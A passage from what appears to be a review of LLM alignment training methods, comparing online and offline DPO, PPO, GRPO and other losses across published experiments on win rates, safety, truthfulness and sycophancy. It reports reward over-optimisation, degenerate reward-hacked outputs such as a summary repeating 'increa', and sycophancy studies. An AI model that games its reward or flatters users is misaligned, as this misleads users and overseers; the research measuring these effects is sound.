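Their main experiment used DPO with the same settings for all the training. A reward model was trained on the same human judgments as offline DPO. For online DPO, the SFT model generated 25 summaries of each post, and the summaries with the highest and lowest reward became a training pair. All the sampling happened once, before training, so this was a single round of iterative DPO. Online and offline DPO took the same number of training steps. With GPT-4o as the judge, online DPO's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, and this lead stayed about the same with less preference data.

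A round of online DPO also improved a model already trained with offline DPO, and improved it more than a second pass through the original pairs did. The online round used the offline DPO model as its new reference, so the model could drift further. However, the round also improved an objective that combines the fit to the human judgments with a KL penalty, so extra drift is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

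Swamy and colleagues considered five other explanations before settling on their own.

| Explanation | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Fresh samples are valuable in themselves | The reward model that labels them learned from the same judgments, so they add no information about preferences |
| Offline DPO fails to stay near the reference model | Online DPO had the same form of penalty and still won; adding a KL penalty on fresh samples doesn't close the whole gap |
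| More samples make the optimisation easier | Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely changed the win rate |
| Reward models benefit more from varied data | A round of online DPO still improved the offline DPO model when all the original pairs came from the SFT model |
| Reward models handle unfamiliar responses better | They do, but they are also more accurate on familiar ones, so the cause remains unexplained |

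They consider these factors insufficient but don't rule them out. The case against the first factor is the weakest because it rests on an argument about information rather than an experiment. Gopalan and colleagues' example showed that new samples can change where training ends even if their labels add no information.

Swamy and colleagues' test of varied data even contains some evidence that fresh samples help. In that test, the SFT model wrote all the original pairs and GPT-4o labelled them. Online DPO from the SFT model did no better than offline DPO, although it had done 10 to 12 points better when the pairs came from a mixture of models. The simplest explanation is that offline DPO no longer had to learn from other models' responses. But GPT-4o was also the final judge, so its labels may have helped offline DPO too.

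Two further tests support the idea that online DPO does better because judging is easier than writing. If so, its advantage should disappear when the two are equally hard. To make writing easier, Swamy and colleagues limited the summaries to two words, and a round of online DPO improved the offline model's win rate by only about one point. To make judging harder, they replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a particular human summary. A judge would have to know that summary, and anyone who knew it could copy it. Online DPO did not raise the score, even though there was room to improve, since another pass of offline DPO raised it slightly.

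These predictions could have failed, but other theories make them too. There are far fewer two-word summaries than full ones, so fixed pairs are more likely to cover the good ones. A reward model without access to the human summary will also predict ROUGE-L scores inaccurately, and Zhang and colleagues' results with noisy labels show that an inaccurate reward model is enough to remove the benefit of fresh responses. Better evidence is that a reward model much smaller than the summariser picked the best of many summaries almost as well as one of equal size, and a much larger one did no better. Judging seems to require relatively little capacity, at least for this task.

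### Where offline training keeps up

Sampling is slow and expensive when each response involves many actions in the outside world. In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to research questions on the web. A trial of GRPO cost about $350 in search fees for 50 training steps, each of which took 20 to 30 minutes. They instead used SFT on 33,000 successful research sessions, followed by DPO on 21,000 pairs. The resulting 8-billion-parameter model, also called OffSeeker, competes well with agents trained by online reinforcement learning.

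| Model | GAIA | BrowseComp-ZH | BrowseComp | HLE | XBench | WebWalkerQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffSeeker after SFT | 47.6 | 24.2 | 10.6 | 11.7 | 48.0 | 60.0 |
| OffSeeker after DPO | 51.5 | 26.6 | 12.8 | 13.8 | 49.0 | 61.7 |
| WebExplorer-8B, with online training | 47.6 | 31.8 | 14.6 | 12.4 | 53.0 | 58.0 |

OffSeeker beats WebExplorer on three benchmarks and loses to it on three. It also beats WebSailor-32B, a model four times its size, by 26.6 to 25.5 on BrowseComp-ZH.

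This shows that good offline data can produce a competitive agent, but online training might still have improved it. The agents learned from different data, and OffSeeker already had most of its final performance after SFT. Among models measured on the same benchmarks before and after reinforcement learning, WebSailor-v2 rose from 28.3 to 44.1 on BrowseComp-ZH, while DeepDive-9B fell from 15.7 to 15.1. OffSeeker's DPO stage also isn't entirely offline in the usual sense. The SFT model wrote the sessions in the DPO pairs and a strong language model scored them, which amounts to one round of iterative DPO.

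Offline training can also be enough when a model learns by imitation, but as in Gopalan and colleagues' example, the outcome depends on the model's capacity. *Towards Understanding the Benefits of Online Imitation Learning* (2026) finds that a student model trained on fixed examples matches its expert on arithmetic puzzles and reasoning tasks if it can represent the expert's behaviour. If it can't, the paper proves that offline imitation has an unavoidable limit.

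### How much is left for the loss

These experiments suggest that the policy-gradient loss explains little of RLHF's advantage. DPO and GRPO produced similar models when they received new responses and scores from the same source. A loss does need to lower the probability of bad responses, at least when good ones are rare, but DPO and PPO both do that.

The experiments don't separate the other two causes, fresh responses and the reward model, as completely. In mathematics with an automatic checker, fresh responses help even when the judge stays the same. Zhang and colleagues compared two judges on fresh responses and found that a separate reward model helps too. The two causes had nearly equal effects in that experiment, but they may not in other tasks, because a reward model's value depends on its accuracy, and tasks with an automatic checker don't need one.

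None of these experiments runs PPO on a fixed dataset, because PPO's loss assumes that the responses were sampled from a recent version of the model. The evidence about losses therefore comes from training with contrastive losses on newly sampled responses, mostly in models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. It suggests that a developer with a reliable judge would probably gain more from periodically replacing old responses with new ones than from switching from DPO to a policy gradient.

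## Which approach produces better-aligned models in controlled comparisons?

Several groups have compared whole methods, using the same starting model and data, to see which produces the better model. This is more useful to a developer choosing a method than changing one part at a time, which helps explain why a method works. The groups' rankings disagree, partly because they measured different things, and few measured safety or honesty.

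### What the tests measure

People's choices between responses are the most direct evidence of alignment, but collecting them for dozens of models is slow and expensive. Most comparisons instead use a language model or reward model to pick the better of two responses, a classifier to flag unsafe ones, or a program to check answers to problems with known solutions.

A judge's random errors make methods look more alike than they are. *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) estimated that its judge, a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, was right 70% of the time. In the toy case, a response from the target policy beats one from the reference model 77% of the time, counting a tie as half a win, and a model that always answers D would win 95% of the time. If a judge got every kind of pair wrong 30% of the time, the measured win rates would be 61% and 68%, so a real difference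 of 18 points would shrink to 7. With 200 prompts per model, as in that paper, the standard error of the measured difference is about 5 points.

Win rates also don't measure drift. The model that always answers D wins more often than the target policy, even though it scores worse than an untrained model once the KL penalty is included.

Systematic scoring errors can change how models rank. A familiar example is bias toward longer responses, which AlpacaEval 2 corrects for statistically but incompletely. Interconnects' *RLHF roundup* describes PPO models that scored highly on the corrected version as "extremely yappy and a little unhinged".

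Reward scores are even easier to inflate. Some of Spangher and colleagues' models received high rewards while repeating identical outputs, and one model summarised a Reddit post by repeating the fragment "increa".

A benchmark can also be too noisy to be useful. When Sun and colleagues, who developed the RPO losses, trained an 8-billion-parameter model, its reward and win rate under their chosen judge rose clearly, but its MT-Bench score fluctuated without a clear trend. That weakens the evidence for InfoNCA, which rests partly on MT-Bench differences of less than 0.3 points.

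### PPO against DPO in 2024

The first careful comparisons favoured PPO. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, trained Llama-2-7B on the HH dialogues. With GPT-4 as judge, PPO's responses beat DPO's in 42% of comparisons and lost in 30%, with the rest tied. Against iterative DPO, PPO won 36% and lost 28%. A reward model not used in training scored PPO at 0.718, iterative DPO at 0.678 and DPO at 0.611. RRHF and PRO scored 0.523 and 0.529, slightly below the SFT model's 0.532, although both had beaten SFT in their original papers.

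PPO needed a lot of engineering to outperform SFT. On introductory programming problems, a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model solved 38.6% within five attempts after SFT. PPO with small batches lowered this to 18.0%. Normalising the advantages brought it back to 38.1%, larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and letting the reference model slowly follow the trained model raised it to 44.4%. Iterative DPO reached 34.2%, so a comparison with only the first version of PPO would have strongly favoured DPO.

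Their safety experiment is the most informative about alignment. The SafeRLHF dataset labels each pair of responses for both helpfulness and safety, and Xu and colleagues preferred the more helpful response only when both were safe. They then used separate models to measure how often the trained model's responses were safe and how helpful they were compared with those of Beaver, a model released with the dataset.

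| Training of Llama-2-7B | Safe responses | Helpfulness relative to Beaver |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on general instructions | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after SFT on safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe responses | 80.8% | +2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe responses | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterative DPO, fourth round | 99.9% | −2.96 |
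| PPO | 99.5% | +1.69 |

With the right data, DPO came close to PPO's safety or exceeded its helpfulness, but no version did both. Safety scores alone would not have shown this, since a model that refuses every request gets a perfect safety score. Extra SFT on safe responses raised DPO's safety by 16 points, and removing the two kinds of pairs raised it by another 24, without any change to DPO's loss function.

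Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran a broader comparison in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They trained the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model with both methods on five datasets and tested it on 11 benchmarks. DPO learned directly from the preference pairs, while PPO sampled responses to the same prompts and scored them with a reward model fitted to the same pairs.

| PPO's score minus DPO's | Average over five datasets | UltraFeedback only |
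|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | −0.1 | +0.7 |
| Reasoning | +1.3 | +1.1 |
| Coding | +2.9 | +1.8 |
| Truthfulness | −2.5 | +2.2 |
| Safety | +2.3 | −0.1 |
| Instruction-following | +0.1 | +1.6 |
| Overall | +0.7 | +1.2 |

PPO models were safer but less truthful than DPO models on average, and each difference comes mostly from a single dataset. On data from Chatbot Arena, a public website where volunteers vote on responses, PPO scored 12.1 points higher than DPO on safety, but it averaged 0.2 points lower on the other four datasets. Most of the loss in truthfulness comes from Nectar, where PPO scored 8.0 points lower. On UltraFeedback, which produced the best models overall, PPO was more truthful than DPO and equally safe.

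The data mattered far more than the algorithm. When Ivison and colleagues ran DPO on 14 datasets, the overall score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0, compared with 56.8 for the SFT model. Training on Chatbot Arena votes from 2024 lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 58.1. Ivison and colleagues suggest that the site's volunteers tend to prefer more toxic responses. If so, DPO learned the voters' preferences, and a better optimiser would not have helped.

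Better reward models made surprisingly little difference to PPO. Replacing the 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one raised accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 53% to 58%, but raised the overall score only from 62.2 to 62.8. Training the smaller reward model on more varied data raised its RewardBench score from 61.0 to 79.8, but the overall score of the language model trained against it fell slightly, to 61.6.

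### Wider comparisons of methods

PPO did much worse in Spangher and colleagues' experiments. They compared 17 algorithms on Reddit summarisation and the HH dialogues, using 2-billion-parameter Gemma models and more than 3,500 training runs. Each algorithm got the same compute budget to search over three settings with three values each. The table gives some of the algorithms' win rates against the SFT model, as scored by the 7-billion-parameter judge.

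| Algorithm | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 69% | 69% |
| Online DPO | 69% | 69% |
| IPO | 69% | 51% |
| SFT on the best of n samples | 68% | 58% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |
| KTO | 57% | 59% |
| SLiC | 48% | 52% |

Online DPO and two policy-gradient methods share the top places, which fits the evidence that the choice of loss matters little when a method samples new responses. But the table doesn't cover offline DPO, because Spangher and colleagues collected new preferences throughout training.

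IPO tied for second place on summaries but was no better than the SFT model on dialogue, so a ranking from one task can fail to hold on another. The ranking may also partly reflect the hyperparameter search. The best learning rate was often the lowest one tested, and an even lower one might have been better. PPO depends on many more settings than the three that Spangher and colleagues varied, as its results on programming problems suggest.

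GRPO scored 75%, but a judge that erred at random 30% of the time would limit every method to 70%. The judge's error rate must therefore have varied between comparisons, so the true gaps between methods are hard to reconstruct.

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, studied only offline contrastive training and tuned it more thoroughly. They trained with each loss from the same SFT model on the same UltraFeedback pairs, trying at least six values of β with four learning rates. DPO, IPO, SimPO and the contrastive part of ORPO are pairwise losses, which depend only on the gap between two responses. NCA, Cal-DPO, APO-Zero (a form of anchored preference optimisation) and aligned supervised fine-tuning are pointwise losses, which also push each response up or down separately.

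With Llama-3.1-8B, the pairwise losses scored between 19.0 and 21.5 on Arena-Hard, the pointwise losses between 13.5 and 17.3, and the SFT model 2.6. Every pairwise loss also beat every pointwise loss with Mistral 7B. If the grouping made no difference, all four pairwise losses would outscore all four pointwise losses once in 70 times. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the two groups were hard to tell apart, and on Reddit summaries all eight losses won between 87% and 93% of comparisons.

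Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses waste some of the model's capacity. Raising the implicit rewards of C and D by the same amount doesn't change DPO's loss, but it does change NCA's. A model trained with NCA therefore keeps adjusting the overall level of each prompt's rewards when it could be learning to order the pairs it still gets wrong. On this account, the waste matters only for tasks of medium difficulty, because the model has capacity to spare on easy tasks and can't do either job well on hard ones.

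These results conflict with some earlier claims. NCA and Cal-DPO beat DPO in the papers that introduced them, but on Arena-Hard they scored 15.1 and 15.2 against DPO's 19.0. IPO, which lost to DPO in most earlier comparisons, scored 19.1. NCA's main advantage had been in reasoning, which Arena-Hard mostly doesn't test. But pairwise losses also matched or beat pointwise ones when Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Qwen models on mathematics.

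The same experiments provide one of the cleaner comparisons of SFT with contrastive training. After SFT on UltraFeedback alone, Llama-3.1-8B scored 6.7 on length-corrected AlpacaEval 2. Adding DPO on pairs from the same dataset raised the score to 23.4. ORPO, which was designed to remove the need for a separate SFT stage, scored 14.8 in its original one-stage form and 24.1 when its contrastive part followed a separate SFT stage.

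### When the true judge is known

When a model is trained on one group's judgments and tested on another group's benchmark, its score depends both on how well the method satisfied the original judges and on how well those judges agree with the benchmark. Sun and colleagues separate these factors by using a large reward model, Nemotron-4-340B, as a stand-in for the people whose preferences matter, both to label the training pairs and to grade the trained models.

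The researchers started from SFT versions of Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters. For each of 120,000 user prompts, the SFT model wrote several responses, and the researchers paired the best with another chosen at random. For methods that need fresh responses, either the true judge or a reward model fitted to the fixed pairs could score them. The table gives win rates against the SFT model on AlpacaEval's prompts, which come from a different source than the training prompts.

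| Method | Responses | Source of the scores | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | Fixed | True judge | 62.8 | 68.2 |
| DPO | Fixed | True judge | 71.6 | 82.2 |
| SimPO | Fixed | True judge | 72.0 | 77.0 |
| RPO with KL distance | Fixed | True judge | 72.3 | 81.0 |
| RLOO | Fresh | True judge | 74.8 | 76.1 |
| RPO with KL distance | Fresh | True judge | 77.9 | 85.5 |
| RLOO | Fresh | Learned reward model | 56.7 | 53.8 |
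| RPO with KL distance | Fresh | Learned reward model | 58.5 | 52.2 |

Access to the true judge makes the largest difference. With a learned reward model, reinforcement learning barely improved on SFT and did far worse than DPO trained on the same pairs as the reward model. During reinforcement learning, the reward model's scores kept rising while the true judge's scores fell, the usual sign of over-optimisation.

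In Swamy and colleagues' experiments, online DPO with a learned reward model beat offline DPO, but not when the SFT model had written all the original pairs, as it had in Sun and colleagues' work. Sun and colleagues also didn't try to find the best way to train a reward model, so their result is stronger evidence about careless RLHF than about RLHF in general.

Even with the true judge, RLOO at 70 billion parameters did worse than offline DPO. RLOO's training became unstable partway through, while the KL version of RPO stayed stable and gained more reward with less KL divergence. Each 70-billion-parameter result comes from a single run, so the smaller gaps between these results may not be reliable.

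The experiment also retests InfoNCA, the KL version of RPO applied to a list of responses. Using four fixed responses per prompt instead of two changed the win rate from 72.8 to 72.3 at 8 billion parameters and from 80.9 to 81.0 at 70 billion. The improvement Chen and colleagues found from extra responses did not reappear when the responses came from one model and the judge was known.

Repeating the training helped more. After three rounds of online RPO, each starting from the previous round's model and using it as the new reference, the 70-billion-parameter model's win rate reached 93.8%. Offline training also kept improving when each round used newly generated pairs, and its gap with online training narrowed with each round. No human judge checked the final models, so gains from exploiting a bias in Nemotron's scores would be counted as improvement.

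### 240 runs on school mathematics

Answers to math problems can be scored without a judge. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) ran about 240 training runs in a single codebase, starting from instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes. The training data came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and the main test was accuracy on 1,319 held-out problems. The table leaves out two other forms of online reinforcement learning.

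| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 7B, lenient marking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 | – |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | – | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 | 81.0 |
| Online RL (GRPO) | 32.5 | 58.0 | – | – | – |

The ranking of methods changes with model size. At 1.5 billion parameters, online reinforcement learning reached 58.0%, SFT 54.4% and DPO 49.1%. At 7 billion, SimPO rose from last to first with 85.8%, and SFT fell to last with 76.4%, hardly better than the starting model. For every 7-billion-parameter run, Li used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. LoRA made little difference at 3 billion parameters, so it probably doesn't explain the reversal.

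SimPO's win is mostly due to the required answer format. The main marking scheme counts a correct answer in the wrong format as wrong. The 3-billion-parameter starting model scores 10.7% under this scheme but 62.9% under lenient marking, which also accepts other formats. At 7 billion parameters, lenient marking puts DPO first and SimPO less than a point ahead of SFT, which comes last under both schemes.

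SFT learned from the dataset's reference solutions, while the preference methods learned from pairs of the model's own attempts. A model that already solves three quarters of the problems may have little to learn from the reference solutions, so SFT's poor result at 7 billion parameters doesn't show that imitation is a weaker way to learn from the same feedback.

Li also trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model with 20 contrastive losses, five times each. DPO, one of the 20, averaged 49.8%, and none of the others beat it by a statistically significant margin. ORPO had the highest average at 53.9%, followed by DPO-Positive at 53.6%. SimPO was significantly worse than DPO, at 38.2%.

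With 19 comparisons, some differences will look significant by chance, so Li required a p-value below 0.0026 for each. ORPO missed that threshold with a p-value of 0.013. Scores varied so much between runs that a loss function as variable as DPO would have needed a lead of about six points to meet it. Li estimates that the choice of loss function changes the score by about one point, but an experiment this size can't distinguish a one-point effect from a four-point one. The five runs may also not have been fully independent, because for 12 of the 20 loss functions, all five ended with exactly the same training loss.

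Shared settings are another weakness. Li gave SimPO a β of 0.1 and a margin of 0.5, although Meng and colleagues recommend a β of 2 to 2.5. At β = 0.1, the chosen response reaches the margin only when its average log-probability per token exceeds the rejected response's by 5. A pair's gradient weight is 0.62 when this lead is 0 and still 0.60 when it is 1, so the weight hardly responds to what the model has learned. SimPO's failure in the small models may be due more to this setting than to the loss. When Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned each loss, SimPO had the highest Arena-Hard score.

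The advantage of online reinforcement learning also depends on implementation details. The version that reached 58.0% uses a token-level loss, while a sentence-level version reached 39.6% and another collapsed to 5.2%. These differences are larger than the gap between online reinforcement learning and DPO. Li had no online results at 3 or 7 billion parameters, so it's unknown whether the lead holds in the larger models.

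The study found a software bug that may affect other work. A standard data-loading component ignored the random seed, so supposedly independent runs used the same data order. Rerunning five methods at 1.5 billion parameters with working seeds lowered DPO's score from 51.2% to 49.1% and SimPO's from 43.4% to 38.7%, but did not change the ranking.

### Honesty and sycophancy

A model's accuracy on word problems is weak evidence of its honesty. The tests of an instruction-tuned Mistral 7B in *Insights into Alignment* (Saeidi, Verma and colleagues, 2024) included TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions.

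| Further training | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | General knowledge (MMLU) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 49.5 | 37.7 | 61.0 | 7.47 |
| DPO | 68.2 | 33.6 | 61.6 | 7.51 |
| IPO | 67.0 | 38.1 | 60.7 | 7.60 |
| KTO | 67.0 | 38.3 | 61.7 | 7.51 |
| CPO (a contrastive loss plus an SFT term) | 63.9 | 38.5 | 60.5 | 7.08 |

Truthfulness is the only column with a large gap between SFT and the contrastive losses, at 14 to 19 points. But the SFT model was trained on UltraChat, conversations generated by GPT-3.5, while the contrastive models were trained on UltraFeedback, whose ratings explicitly reward truthfulness and honesty. Cui and colleagues also took some of UltraFeedback's prompts from TruthfulQA itself, so if the training file still contained them, part of the gain could come from having seen the test questions in training.

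Ivison and colleagues' results suggest that alignment depends heavily on the training data. DPO raised their model's truthfulness score from 56.6 to 69.3 with UltraFeedback, but lowered it from 56.6 to 54.7 with PRM800k, a small set of mathematics solutions.

Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, is often blamed on training from human preferences, since people tend to like agreement. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tests that idea on the published checkpoints of three open model families, SmolLM3, Tülu 3 and OLMo 3. One test measures how often a model gives up a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question. Another measures how far its opinions on philosophy, politics and language research shift towards the user's.

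Every model family ended up more sycophantic on opinions than its base model, but the increase came from different stages. In OLMo 3, SFT added 8.0 percentage points, DPO added 2.2, and a final stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where an automatic check decides whether an answer is correct, added 11.7. In Tülu 3, DPO added 7.2 points, mostly on philosophical topics, but SFT added more. In SmolLM3, most of the increase came before SFT, and the contrastive stage had no effect.

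Results on the factual test were different. The base models often gave up correct answers, and all three families did so less after SFT than before any post-training. Within SmolLM3, however, SFT raised the rate from 24.5% at the checkpoint just before it to 53.4%. Comparisons with the base models are less reliable because some of their responses were malformed.

SFT generally produced the largest single increase across the paper's measures, so preference training doesn't account for all of the increase. However, this result can't be used to rank the losses, because each stage used different data and started from the previous stage's model.

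Contrastive training can pass on sycophancy, even from data that seem unrelated to it. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes this to the models that wrote the responses. DPO strengthens whatever separates the chosen responses from the rejected ones. If a more sycophantic model wrote the chosen responses, that difference can include traces of its sycophancy, even though no prompt invites flattery. The paper recommends taking both responses from models that are about equally sycophantic. Its experiments cover OLMo and Tülu models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and test only one kind of sycophancy, agreement with the user over several turns of factual multiple-choice questions.

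Neither sycophancy paper reports the comparison that would be most useful to a developer, which would train the same starting model on the same judgments with SFT, a contrastive loss and RLHF, then run the same sycophancy tests on each result. Xu and colleagues came close to this design for harmlessness, and Ivison and colleagues for harmlessness and truthfulness, but both used models from 2023.

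### New kinds of prompts

Sun and colleagues' results held up on unfamiliar prompts. With the 70-billion-parameter model, DPO won 81.7% of comparisons on prompts like those in training and 82.2% on AlpacaEval prompts, while online RPO won 85.7% and 85.5%. Win rates for SimPO and RLOO each fell by about two points on the new prompts. The comparisons relied on one judge, so they show only that the ability to satisfy that judge transferred. Transfer was also incomplete, since training on prompts of the same type as the test prompts worked better than training on synthetic ones.

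Skill at word problems transferred much less in Li's experiments. At 1.5 billion parameters, five methods whose GSM8K scores spanned 19 points all scored between 26.5% and 27.0% on MATH, a set of competition problems, where the standard error is about 0.6 points. On three tests of general reasoning, every trained model stayed within 0.3 points of the starting model, so narrow training did no measurable harm and the choice of method made no measurable difference.

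Neither experiment shows whether safe or honest behaviour transfers better after RLHF than after contrastive training. In Razin and colleagues' DPO runs, however, refusal rates fell by similar amounts on training and held-out prompts, so damage to safe behaviour can transfer.

### The order of stages in open training recipes

Open recipes combine the approaches. The Allen Institute for AI trained both Tülu 3 (2024) and OLMo 3 (2025) with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Hugging Face trained SmolLM3 (2025) with an additional mid-training stage, then SFT, then anchored preference optimisation, a method related to DPO. Few developers publish a checkpoint for every stage, so the sycophancy studies rely on a small group of models.

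There is good evidence for running SFT before contrastive training. When Saeidi and colleagues applied contrastive losses directly to a pretrained Mistral model, DPO and IPO produced worse chat models than SFT did, while KTO and CPO produced comparable ones. The SFT stage can be short. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' experiments, SFT on 10% of UltraChat, about 20,000 examples, was enough for the later contrastive stage to reach at least 95% of the score it reached after SFT on the full dataset.

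The training method that should follow SFT depends on how the responses can be judged. Sun and colleagues recommend repeated online training if the developer has a strong reward model or an automatic checker, as NVIDIA did for a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek did for R1. For human judgments, they recommend several rounds of offline training with new pairs in each round, as Meta did for Llama 3. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 combine DPO for preferences with reinforcement learning for answers that a program can check.
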